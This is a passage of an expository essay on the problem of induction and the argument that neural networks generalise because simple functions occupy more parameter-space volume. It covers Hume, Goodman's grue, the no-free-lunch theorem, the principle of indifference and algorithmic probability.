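# The problem of induction and whether simple functions have more parameter settings than complex ones

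## The problem of induction and the argument from counting settings

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who has eaten bread all her life and found it nourishing expects the next loaf to nourish her too. The problem of induction is to say what, if anything, justifies that expectation. Philosophers have argued about it since the eighteenth century, and many think it has no solution.

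Computer scientists have met a version of the same problem in neural networks, the systems behind modern image recognition and chatbots. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, which engineers adjust until the outputs are right on a finite set of examples. Many rules would fit those examples but give different outputs for other inputs, yet networks often learn a rule that works on new cases. One proposed explanation is that more settings of the numbers may produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so a network that fits its examples has probably learned something simple. If this is true, it might also give us a reason to prefer one rule to another, which induction seems to lack.

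### Hume's argument

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume compared the report that a certain object has always had a certain effect with the prediction that objects that look similar will have similar effects. He granted that people always infer the prediction from the report, and asked what reasoning they use to do so.

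Leah Henderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Induction*, breaks Hume's argument into numbered steps. The argument starts from the claim that moving from report to prediction relies on the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which she calls the Uniformity Principle. That assumption needs support, and Hume recognised only two kinds of reasoning that could provide it.

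Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry and arithmetic, proves things that nobody can deny without contradiction. But we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course. Hume's example is a substance that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow, yet tastes of salt or feels like fire. Anyone can conceive of this, so logic alone cannot rule it out.

That leaves what Hume called probable reasoning, which draws on experience. Using it to justify the Uniformity Principle is "going in a circle". Arguing that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far moves from observed cases to unobserved ones, and so already relies on the principle.

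If neither sort of reasoning supports the principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the premise that past loaves nourished us to the conclusion that the next one will. Henderson distinguishes this result from the stronger conclusion that nobody is justified in expecting the next loaf to nourish. The stronger conclusion also requires the premise that an inference is unjustified without such a chain of reasoning.

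Logic cannot show that the next loaf will nourish, but perhaps it can show that the loaf very likely will, which is a possible way out of the problem. Henderson notes that the point about contradiction does not rule this out, and several philosophers have tried to construct such a proof. An argument from counting is a natural candidate, since counting possibilities is mathematics and yields a probability.

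### Which pattern continues

Even if we grant the Uniformity Principle, it does not specify in which respects unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume remarked that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects every egg to taste the same. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman developed this vagueness into a separate problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

Goodman invented the word "grue". Fix some future time *t*. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" thus fit the record equally well, and both continue a pattern that has held without exception. But the first rule predicts that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue,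 without requiring any emerald to change colour.

Goodman argued that "grue" looks like an artificial compound with a date hidden in it only to people who start with "green" and "blue". He defined "bleen" to apply to blue things examined before *t* and to green things not examined before *t*. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so to that person the date would be hidden in "green". Anyone who prefers the green rule because it is simpler therefore has to explain why simplicity in one vocabulary counts for more than simplicity in the other.

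The same difficulty arises for functions, without any made-up words. A function here means a complete assignment of outputs to inputs, whatever mechanism produces it. Suppose each input is three binary digits, so that there are eight possible inputs, and each output is 0 or 1. Suppose also that someone has observed the outputs for six of the eight inputs.

| Input | Observed output | Rule: copy the first digit | Rule: follow the majority |
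|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | not yet observed | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | not yet observed | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rules match all six observations but disagree on both of the remaining inputs. Two other functions also fit, one that gives 0 on both remaining inputs and one that gives 1 on both. So four functions fit in total, and for each unseen input, two of them give 0 and two give 1. In general, if *u* inputs are unseen, 2 to the power *u* functions fit the observations, and for each unseen input, half of them give 0 and half give 1. With twenty unseen inputs, more than a million functions fit.

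Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the data do not determine the function. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), which explains recent machine learning to philosophers, describes a learning system that has fitted its data perfectly as a textbook case. Whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well is its inductive bias. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) concludes from the no-free-lunch theorems of computer science that every learner must have one.

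### Networks, settings and training

A neural network computes its output in layers. For an image, the input is a list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the products. It then applies a simple, fixed operation to each sum (often replacing negative values with zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer might produce ten scores, one for each possible label.

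The weights are the network's parameters. A parameter setting, or "setting" for short, is one choice of values for all of them. A setting determines the network's output for every possible input, so each setting gives exactly one function.

Training searches for a setting of the weights that gives the right outputs on a collection of examples, the training data. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, usually starts from random weights. A program runs the network on a small random batch of examples and measures the error in its outputs. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and shifts all the weights a little in the better direction. It repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. The program never uses cases outside the training data, so the error it measures doesn't depend on them.

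Engineers want the network to give correct output on cases it was not trained on, which is called generalisation. To estimate how well it generalises, they set aside some examples, the test data, and check the trained network on them.

Before large networks succeeded, there was good reason to expect that too many parameters would ruin generalisation. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height. If a straight line passes close to fifty points, the fifty-first is likely to lie near it too. A curve with fifty adjustable numbers can pass through almost any fifty points, so its fit is no evidence that it will pass near the next one, and it may swing wildly between them. Statisticians call this overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical treatment, measures the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly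 its flexibility in fitting any data, and that the theory guarantees a close match between performance on training data and on new data only when this capacity is limited.

Modern networks are overparameterised: they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) states the conventional expectation that models with many more parameters than examples should generalise badly, and adds that the networks do well anyway. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Without weight decay or data augmentation, two common measures against overfitting, the network labelled every training picture correctly and still got 85.75 per cent of the test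 pictures right, where guessing would get 10 per cent. When they trained the same network on random labels instead, it again fitted every training picture, but its test accuracy dropped to 9.78 per cent.

Networks can be trained to fit random labels, so training can in practice reach an enormous range of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if training could reach only a modest range of well-behaved functions, however many the network could express, it should have failed to fit those labels. We can therefore infer very little about the score on new data from a perfect score on the training data alone. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the result refuted no theorem. The guarantees of the classical theory hold under conditions that these networks do not meet, and a learner can do well without a guarantee, but there was still no explanation of why these networks do.

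### The volume argument

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the explanation in the relation between settings and functions. Their parameter-function map is the rule that takes each setting to the function it computes. Write *M* for the map and *θ* for a setting, so that *M*(*θ*) is the function that the network computes with that setting. Now choose a probability distribution over settings, for instance the one from which engineers draw a network's starting weights. The volume of a function *f* is the probability of drawing a setting that computes it:

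V(f) = P(M(θ) = f)

Taken over all functions, these volumes make up the prior over functions, that is, the probability that each function receives before the network has seen any data. If training then lands on settings that fit the data with no other preference among them, the probability that it ends with a given function that fits is

V(f) / (sum of V(g) over all functions g that fit the data)

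and functions that do not fit get probability zero.

In the table above, four functions fit the six observations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of all settings compute "copy the first digit", 4 per cent compute "follow the majority", and 3 per cent compute each of the other two. Together they cover 20 per cent of the settings. A setting drawn at random from that 20 per cent has a 50 per cent chance of computing "copy the first digit" and a 65 per cent chance of giving the output 1 for the unseen input 100. Counting settings therefore favours the output 1, whereas counting functions gave an even split between 0 and 1.

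The volume argument is the claim that real networks work like this and that the predictions tend to be good. It has four premises.

1. Many parameter settings compute the same function.
2. Simpler functions have more settings than complex ones.
3. Training picks functions roughly in proportion to their volume, among those that fit the data.
4. The functions worth learning are simple in the same sense.

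Therefore, trained networks tend to generalise.

The counting argument needs Premise 1 because, if every function had exactly one parameter setting, no function could have more settings than any other. A simple example of different settings giving the same function is a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights 2 and 3 give the same function as the weights 1 and 6, because only the product matters.

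Premise 2 needs a measure of simplicity. Researchers usually use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen universal machine (a computer that can run any program). Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prediction method is also based on it. To apply it to a function, one can write the function's outputs as a string. "Copy the first digit" becomes 00001111 and "follow the majority" becomes 00010111. A longer string like the first would have a very short description. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they use a complexity proxy, such as the string's length after compression. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the bias in networks is exponential: the largest volume a function can have shrinks by a constant factor with each added unit of complexity.

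The premise compares one simple function with one complex function, so it doesn't imply that simple functions together fill most of the space. Complex functions are exponentially more numerous, as Valle Pérez and colleagues note. If each extra bit of complexity halved the volume of a function and doubled the number of functions, every level of complexity would have the same total volume. How steeply volume falls with complexity therefore matters as much as whether it falls.

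Premise 3 extends the argument from the map to trained networks. A function's volume determines how likely it is when settings are chosen at random, but gradient descent follows a path through the settings. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent samples the settings with zero training error nearly uniformly, and they call this assumption informal. If it holds, a function with zero training error and a thousand times the volume of another such function is about a thousand times as likely to be the result of training.

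Premise 4 is about the world, or at least about the tasks people give to networks. It is needed because a learner that reliably found simple functions would do badly wherever the true function was complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect the functions behind real tasks to be structured, and therefore to have short descriptions, and cite earlier work in support. The premise includes the phrase "in the same sense" because a function could be short to describe in words and still take up little volume in a network's parameter space, or the reverse, and premises 2 and 4 would then be about different kinds of simplicity.

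Writers on AI safety have used similar counts, with goals in place of functions, to predict which goals a trained system would acquire.

### Explaining success and justifying expectation

Someone might want the volume argument to explain why networks generalise as well as they do, which is a descriptive question. They might also want it to answer the normative question of whether anyone is justified in expecting a network, or any other learner biased towards simple functions, to be right about the next case.

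Hume explained induction without justifying it. He found no reasoning behind it, so he explained it by custom. After seeing flame and heat together many times, people come to expect heat when they see flame. Henderson reports that some recent commentators think Hume was concerned only with explaining what people do, and never concluded that induction is unjustified. But a habit can be explained and still be a bad one. Similarly, an exact account of why networks settle on simple functions would leave open whether preferring simple functions is justified.

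Researchers who study networks more often take up the descriptive question. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because nobody deliberately designed the preference for simple functions into the networks, so it needs explaining. They also observe that the explanation has a direct normative counterpart, the advice to build learners that have a very wide range of functions and prefer the simple ones among those that fit the data. Anyone who follows this advice relies on the preference continuing to work.

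As part of an explanation, premise 4 can be a claim about tasks on which networks have already succeeded, and researchers can check it against the test data for those tasks. Even then, the explanation also assumes uniformity, since the standard theory supposes that training cases and new cases come independently from the same distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the "uniformity of nature", though not one at stake in the puzzle about generalisation. As part of a justification, premise 4 has to cover functions and cases that nobody has examined yet. Inferring that those will be simple because the ones examined so far were simple is itself an induction.

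## Why the answer depends on what is counted

The volume argument counts parameter settings. Someone who instead counts functions and gives each one the same probability can never learn anything about unseen cases, even though treating all functions equally looks fairer.

### Equal weight on every function

There are 2 to the power 8, or 256, functions that give an output of 0 or 1 for each of the eight inputs of three binary digits. Suppose someone gives each function a probability of 1/256. Half of the functions output 1 for the input 111, so before any observation she gives that output a probability of 1/2. She then sees that the output for each of the other seven inputs is 1. Two functions still fit, one that outputs 1 for 111 and one that outputs 0. They started with the same probability, so the probability of 1 is still 1/2, as it would be after any other seven outputs.

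*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a similar example about breakfast. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether her oatmeal will be tasty, using only her record of the mornings before. There are eight possible histories. A prediction rule gives a guess for each of seven possible records (the empty one, two of one morning and four of two mornings), so there are 2^7 = 128 rules. Each rule gets all three mornings right in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in another three, and gets every morning wrong in one. So over the eight histories, "expect the same as yesterday" does exactly as well as "expect the opposite of yesterday".

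### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this result, which computer scientists call the no-free-lunch theorem. In its simplest form, the set of inputs is finite and each input has one of two outputs. The training inputs come independently from some probability distribution, which can be any distribution at all, and they leave some inputs unseen. A learning algorithm is any fixed rule *A* that takes the training data *S* and returns a function *A*(*S*). Its error *L* is the probability that this function gives the wrong output for an input from outside the training data, with every mistake counting the same. Finally, every function from inputs to outputs is equally likely to be the true one. Then, for every algorithm,

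E[L(A(S))] = 1/2

where E is the average over all possible true functions and all training data of a given size.

The proof uses the same argument as the three-digit example. For any training data and any unseen input, half of the functions that fit the data agree with the algorithm's prediction and half disagree, so the algorithm is wrong for half of them. Its average error over all unseen inputs and all sets of training data is therefore one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also state the theorem for noisy outputs, where each input has its own chance of producing a 1. Equal weight then means that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely, independently for each input.

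The theorem covers even cross-validation, a method that almost everyone trusts. A researcher hides part of the data, trains several algorithms on the rest, and uses the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the hidden part. On average, this does no better than anti-cross-validation, in which she uses the one that makes the most. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert similarly concluded that reasoning alone cannot connect how well a function fits the training data with how well it predicts other data. Anyone who trains a neural network to fit its data is therefore implicitly assuming something about the physical world.

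The theorem concerns errors on unseen inputs only, whereas learning theory usually concerns errors on all inputs. This makes little difference in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with forty binary features, equally likely inputs and fewer than a million examples, the two average errors differ by less than about one in a million. How we score mistakes matters more. Wolpert found that algorithms differ on average under other scores, such as the squared difference between the guess and the truth. If the outputs are 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, while always guessing 1 gives an average of 0.5. But neither guess uses the data, so the advantage of guessing 0.5 doesn't come from learning.

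Most of the dispute about the theorem concerns the equal weight it gives to every function. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, identify this as the crucial step. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who concluded that equal weights define a universe in which learning is impossible. If so, the theorem is unsurprising, since it shows only that all algorithms are equally good where none can learn anything.

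Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and doesn't advocate believing in them. He adds that denying them is not enough to justify a particular algorithm, because unequal weights could just as well favour its rivals. There are even unequal weights under which all algorithms still do equally well, as Lattimore and Hutter note in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). Wolpert's point is clearest if we write an algorithm's expected performance as a sum over functions:

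expected performance of A = sum over f of P(f) × (performance of A on f)

Here *P*(*f*) is the probability that *f* is the true function. The algorithm determines how well it does on each function and the world determines *P*(*f*), so an algorithm succeeds when it does well on functions with high *P*(*f*).

Premise 4 of the volume argument, that the functions worth learning are simple, is a claim about *P*(*f*).

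Wolpert also argued in 1996 that anyone who relies on an algorithm must show that the true weights favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that equal weights need justifying just as much. They also doubt that there is any objective probability distribution over all possible learning problems. They still accept that for any fixed rule from data to predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. This weaker result doesn't need such a distribution.

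### Two ways to count coin tosses

Equal weights don't always prevent learning. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared two ways of assigning them in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Four tosses of an unfamiliar coin show the difference.

Four coin tosses can produce sixteen different sequences of heads and tails. We could give each sequence a probability of 1/16. Or we could give each number of heads from 0 to 4 a probability of 1/5, and divide that probability equally among the sequences with that number of heads.

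| Number of heads | Number of sequences | Probability of each sequence, equal weight on sequences | Probability of each sequence, equal weight on numbers of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Suppose the first three tosses land heads. The full sequence must then be either HHHH or HHHT. With equal weight on sequences, these are equally probable, so the probability of a fourth head is 1/2. With equal weight on numbers of heads, HHHH has a probability of 1/5 and HHHT has a probability of 1/20, so the probability of a fourth head is

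(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5

If every possible number of heads is equally likely beforehand, the probability of another head after *n* heads in *n* tosses is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the rule of succession of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, by the philosopher Michael Huemer, mentions that Laplace used the rule to put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,200 to 1.

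Both methods treat the items on a list as equally likely, but they use different lists. Weighting the 256 functions equally is the same as weighting sequences equally, because a function on eight inputs is a sequence of eight outputs. Carnap objected that weighting sequences equally amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future".

Equal weight on numbers of heads avoids this only because it favours uniform sequences. It makes HHHH six times as probable as HHTT before anyone has tossed the coin. But equal weight on sequences also involves a strong expectation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's observation that, if we extend this method to infinite sequences, it gives a probability of 1 to a sequence that is half heads in the long run and that no computer program could generate. Someone who adopts it is therefore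 certain in advance that there is no computable pattern to find.

Logic doesn't exclude either method. Huemer points out that the sceptic's probabilities are the ones we would all use for a coin we knew to be fair, where fifty heads in a row wouldn't change the probability of heads on the next toss. Carnap favoured giving equal weight to each possible number of heads for a time, but later withdrew his support.

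### The principle of indifference

Anyone who uses equal weights in this way relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities have equal probability when we know of nothing that favours one of them. Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) gives a simple motivation for it. If we had more reason to believe one possibility than another, we would have a reason to prefer it. So if we have no reason to prefer either, we must have equal reason to believe each.

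In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed how much a probability can depend on the way we describe the possibilities. He imagined a circle with the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside it, and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

We could fix one end of the chord and treat every position of the other end as equally likely. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the fixed end, the chord is longer than a side when its other end lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3. We could instead treat every distance between the chord and the centre, from zero to the radius, as equally likely. The chord is longer than a side when this distance is less than half the radius, so the answer is 1/2. Or we could treat every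 position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle as equally likely. The chord is longer than a side when its midpoint is within half a radius of the centre. That region has a quarter of the circle's area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each answer is correct for some way of picking the chord. If someone spins a pointer twice to pick the chord's two ends, the answer is 1/3. The paradox arises because the question omits the method for picking the chord.

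Perhaps we can dismiss some descriptions as artificial, but Huemer notes that this doesn't help with induction, because giving equal weight to every sequence is not clearly artificial. To illustrate an artificial description, he imagines a stranger with a playing card in his pocket. The probability that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. Someone could reach 1/6 by giving equal weight to "a three", "a four" and "something else", and then splitting the fours equally between clubs and other suits, but hardly anyone would find that natural.

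Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference only to the most basic description, meaning the one whose facts explain the others. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 inches, and we want the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 inch. Equal weight on lengths gives 1/2. Equal weight on amounts of material, which run up to 8 cubic inches, gives 1/8. Huemer chooses 1/8, because the number of molecules in a cube explains how long its sides are. A reader of his post disagreed about which description is basic, objecting that the manufacturer's intentions come before the molecules and that making a cube requires measuring its edges, which favours 1/2.

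When Huemer applies his proposal to induction, it seems at first to favour the sceptic. The individual tosses explain why half of them landed heads, and the proportion doesn't explain the tosses. But he argues that something else explains both, namely the coin's objective chance of landing heads, a physical tendency that depends on its shape and balance and exists before anyone tosses it. We should therefore give equal weight to every value of that chance, *c*, between 0 and 1. For a given *c*, the probability of *n* heads in a row is *c* to the power *n*. Averaged over all values of *c*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1), and for *n* + 1 heads it comes to 1/(*n* + 2). The probability of another head after *n* heads is therefore

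(1/(n+2)) / (1/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+2)

This is Laplace's rule again, but now Huemer has a reason for counting this way.

He accepts that the argument requires a particular view of laws of nature. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, hold that laws only summarise what happens. On this view individual events are basic, so the sceptic's argument succeeds.

Huemer's calculation also assumes that a single chance governs all the tosses. If each toss had its own chance, and we gave equal weight to every value of each chance separately, the probability of heads would be 1/2 every time. The noisy version of the no-free-lunch theorem uses the same weights. A single chance is plausible for a coin because we know from experience that coins keep their shape. For nature in general, the assumption that the same chances govern observed and unobserved cases is very close to Hume's Uniformity Principle.

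### Counting samples

The philosophers Donald Williams, in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and David Stove, in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986), defended induction by counting samples. If we list every possible sample of 1,000 from a million emeralds, about 99 per cent or more of the samples have a share of green within four percentage points of the share in the whole million, whatever that share is. This follows from arithmetic, without any assumption about emeralds. If we then examine 1,000 of the emeralds and all of them are green, our sample probably resembles the population, since nearly all samples do, so probably at least 96 per cent of the million are green.

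The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns samples in general, and we know that ours is entirely green. Suppose that every function assigning "green" or "not green" to the million emeralds is equally likely. Under nearly all of these functions, about half of the emeralds are green. About 99 per cent of samples still resemble the population. But if we draw 1,000 green emeralds, we should conclude that we have one of the rare misleading samples, because about half of the other 999,000 are probably not green. So the Williams–Stove argument works only if we have already rejected the assumption that every function is equally likely.

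Another objection is that the count treats every sample as equally likely, but we didn't draw ours that way. Every sample of 1,000 emeralds would have the same chance of selection if someone numbered all the emeralds and picked 1,000 by lottery. In practice, miners dig where they can reach, and today's sample can't include emeralds that will be dug up next century, so most of the samples in the count could never have been ours. A defender can reply that we have no reason to think the accessible emeralds are unusual, so we should treat our sample like any other. But this reply relies on the principle of indifference again, and Hume's question was why we should expect the emeralds we haven't seen to resemble the ones we have.

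The same count also works for Goodman's "grue" (green if examined before a certain time, blue if not). Most large samples resemble the population in their share of grue things, just as they do in their share of green things. If we examine 1,000 emeralds before that time and all are green, then all are also grue. The argument would then show both that nearly all emeralds are green and that nearly all are grue, which is impossible if many are still unexamined at that time. A defender of the argument needs some reason besides the count of samples to keep "green" and exclude "grue".

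### Counting parameter settings

It seems better to count a network's parameter settings than the functions they produce. The weights cause the outputs, so by Huemer's test they are more basic than the function. We may not need the principle of indifference either. A program draws the starting weights from a distribution that engineers have chosen, often a bell curve centred on zero. A function's volume, meaning the probability of drawing weights that produce it, is therefore a physical fact about this procedure, like the odds in a lottery. Bertrand's paradox doesn't arise, because we know exactly how the program picks the weights.

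The volumes still depend on which procedure the engineers chose. For example, a tiny network might take one input *x*, which is 0 or 1, multiply it by an adjustable weight *w*, and add an adjustable bias *b*. It outputs 1 if the result is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The output for *x* = 0 depends only on whether *b* is above zero, and the output for *x* = 1 depends only on whether *w* + *b* is, so the network can compute four functions. If a program draws *w* and *b* independently from bell curves centred on zero, the volumes depend on how wide the two curves are relative to each other.

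| Width of the curves | Always 0 | Always 1 | Copy the input | Reverse the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias ten times as wide as weight | 48.4% | 48.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Equal widths | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Weight ten times as wide as bias | 26.6% | 26.6% | 23.4% | 23.4% |

The two constant functions always have the most volume, but their lead varies greatly. Suppose we have seen that the input 0 gives the output 1, so only "always 1" and "reverse the input" fit. If the widths are equal, a random setting that fits has a 75 per cent chance of giving the output 1 for the input 1. This rises to 97 per cent with the wide bias and drops to 53 per cent with the wide weight. If we keep narrowing the bias, the chance approaches 50 per cent, the same as if every function had equal weight. So even when a physical procedure fixes the weight of each function, it may give almost no guidance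 about the unseen case.

Changing how we write the network has a similar effect. Suppose one network multiplies its input by a single weight and another multiplies it by two weights in turn, with every weight drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. Both networks can multiply the input by any number between −1 and 1. The multiplier has a 10 per cent chance of lying between −0.1 and 0.1 in the first network, but about a 33 per cent chance in the second, because the product is small whenever either weight is small enough. Indifference gives no reason to prefer either network, since the weights are spread evenly in both.

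Even for one network and one way of drawing its weights, the volumes describe only that network. In the table, the volume of 37.5 per cent for "always 1" is the chance that a random setting computes that function. The *P*(*f*) in Wolpert's sum is instead the chance that the function is true of whatever the network is supposed to learn about. Anyone who wants to use volumes as probabilities of being true therefore needs a reason to think that functions with larger volumes are also more likely to be true.

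## Why simple programs have more realisations

The volume of a network's parameter space that produces a given function depends on the network's design and the distribution of its initial weights. Computer programs are a clearer case, because a short calculation shows why a simple function should have more programs that compute it than a complex one.

Imagine a computer whose programs are strings of 30 binary digits, or bits. It reads a string from left to right until it reaches an instruction to stop, and ignores the rest. Suppose the shortest program for some function is 10 bits long. The other 20 bits can be anything without changing what the computer does, so at least 2^20, or 1,048,576, of the strings compute this function. If the shortest program for another function is 20 bits long, only 10 bits are spare, so that program has 2^10, or 1,024, versions.

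In general, if strings have *L* bits and the shortest program for a function has *k* bits, the function's share of all the strings is at least

2^(L − k) / 2^L = 2^(−k)

The length *L* cancels out, so about a thousandth of all strings implement the 10-bit program and about a millionth implement the 20-bit program, however long the strings are.

The computer has to accept any values for the unused bits. If it accepted only zeros there, the 10-bit program and the 20-bit program would each have exactly one version.

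For some functions to have more versions than others, their programs must also be shorter. A different computer might read its first eight bits as the outputs for the eight possible three-bit inputs and ignore the other 22. Each of the 256 functions would then have 2^22 versions. Although most of the bits are spare, every function gets equal weight, which prevents any learning about unseen cases.

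### Complexity and probability on a universal machine

The general theory concerns universal Turing machines. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with fixed rules and unlimited memory, and a universal one can imitate all the others. As in the example, we assume that the machine can tell where a program ends, so no program is the beginning of another. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* on a universal machine *U* is then

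K(x) = length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x

A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a short program can print them with a loop. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(*n* − 10) programs with fewer than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of *n* bits have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

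No program can compute *K* for every string. If one could, we could use it in a short program that finds and prints the first string with a complexity of more than a million bits. But that string would then have a short program, so its complexity could not be more than a million bits.

Ray Solomonoff came to this idea through the problem of induction. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's, and he introduced complexity only as a step towards a universal prior probability. He published the basic ideas in a report in 1960 and a full account in 1964.

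To define this probability, imagine feeding the machine an endless series of coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The algorithmic probability of *x* is the chance that the flips begin with a program that prints *x*:

P(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print x

A particular program of *k* bits comes up with probability 2^(−*k*), the same share as in the count of 30-bit strings. In 1974 the mathematician Leonid Levin proved the coding theorem, which connects this probability to complexity:

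2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

Here *c* is a constant that depends on the machine but not on *x*. The left-hand inequality follows from the surplus-bits argument. The shortest program for *x* contributes 2^(−*K*(*x*)), and any other programs for *x* can only add to that, so every simple string has a high probability.

The right-hand inequality rules out the possibility that complex strings are as probable as simple ones. The surplus-bits argument left this open because it gave only a minimum for each function. Under that argument alone, a string with no program shorter than 1,000 bits could still have so many long programs that one random program in a million would print it.

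Levin's proof shows that such a string would have a short program too. Suppose we give every string a codeword, and give more probable strings shorter ones, as Morse code does with common letters. A string with a probability of one in a million gets a codeword of about 20 bits. A decoder followed by this codeword forms a program that prints the string. The same decoder works for all strings, so its length is a constant, and the string's complexity is at most about 20 bits plus that constant. The decoder cannot calculate the probabilities exactly, because some programs run forever. But it can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and assign codewords as its estimates rise.

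### Changing the machine

Both quantities depend on which universal machine we choose. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal machines *U* and *V*, someone can write a program that makes *U* imitate *V*. With this program in front, any program for *V* also runs on *U*. Complexities on *U* are therefore greater than those on *V* by at most the length of the imitating program, and the same is true in the other direction. So for some constant *c* and every string *x*,

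|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

For probabilities, as MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* notes, a change of machine makes a difference of at most a constant factor.

For two fixed machines, the constant becomes negligible compared with the length of the string as strings get longer. But it may be very large compared with the complexity of a particular string. The three-digit functions "copy the first digit" and "follow the majority" are each strings of only eight bits. An imitating program is likely to be much longer than that, so the invariance theorem allows either function to be the simpler one.

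We can even design a machine that makes any string we like simple. The machine prints that string if the first bit of its program is 0. If the first bit is 1, it runs the remaining bits as a program for *U*. This machine is universal, and the complexity of every other string is at most one bit higher than it was on *U*, but the chosen string now has a complexity of 1. Sterkenburg writes that when we choose the machines after fixing the sequence, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything". This is very close to Goodman's problem, since a machine with "grue" built in would make the grue rule short and the green rule long.

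Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, suggest that dependence on the machine may not matter much, because it mainly affects strings of low complexity and much of the real world is highly complex. This is right for estimating roughly how complex something is, but premise 2 of the volume argument, that simpler functions have more settings, compares functions with each other. If two strings have complexities of 10,000 and 10,050 bits, a machine-dependent constant of 100 bits is enough to reverse their order.

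### Maps that are not universal machines

A neural network's parameter-function map is much less powerful than a universal machine. It always finishes its calculation, and it can produce only the functions that its design allows. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, asked how much of the coding theorem still holds for such limited maps. For a neural network, the input would be a parameter setting and the output would be a whole function.

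They kept only the upper limit on probability. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of inputs that produce the output *x*, which is the output's volume. Their bound is

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

Here *K̃*(*x*) is a proxy for the complexity of *x*, usually based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts the distinct patterns in a string. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the output.

A simple map cannot give a large share of its inputs to a complex output, because the large share would make a short description of that output possible. In a simplified version of the argument, suppose that one input in a thousand produces *x*. At most a thousand outputs can have a share that large, so if we run the map on every input and list the outputs from most to least common, *x* is among the first thousand. We can then describe *x* completely by describing the map, saying how many inputs it has,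 and giving *x*'s position on the list, which takes about 10 bits. If the map is simple, this description is short, so *x* cannot be complex.

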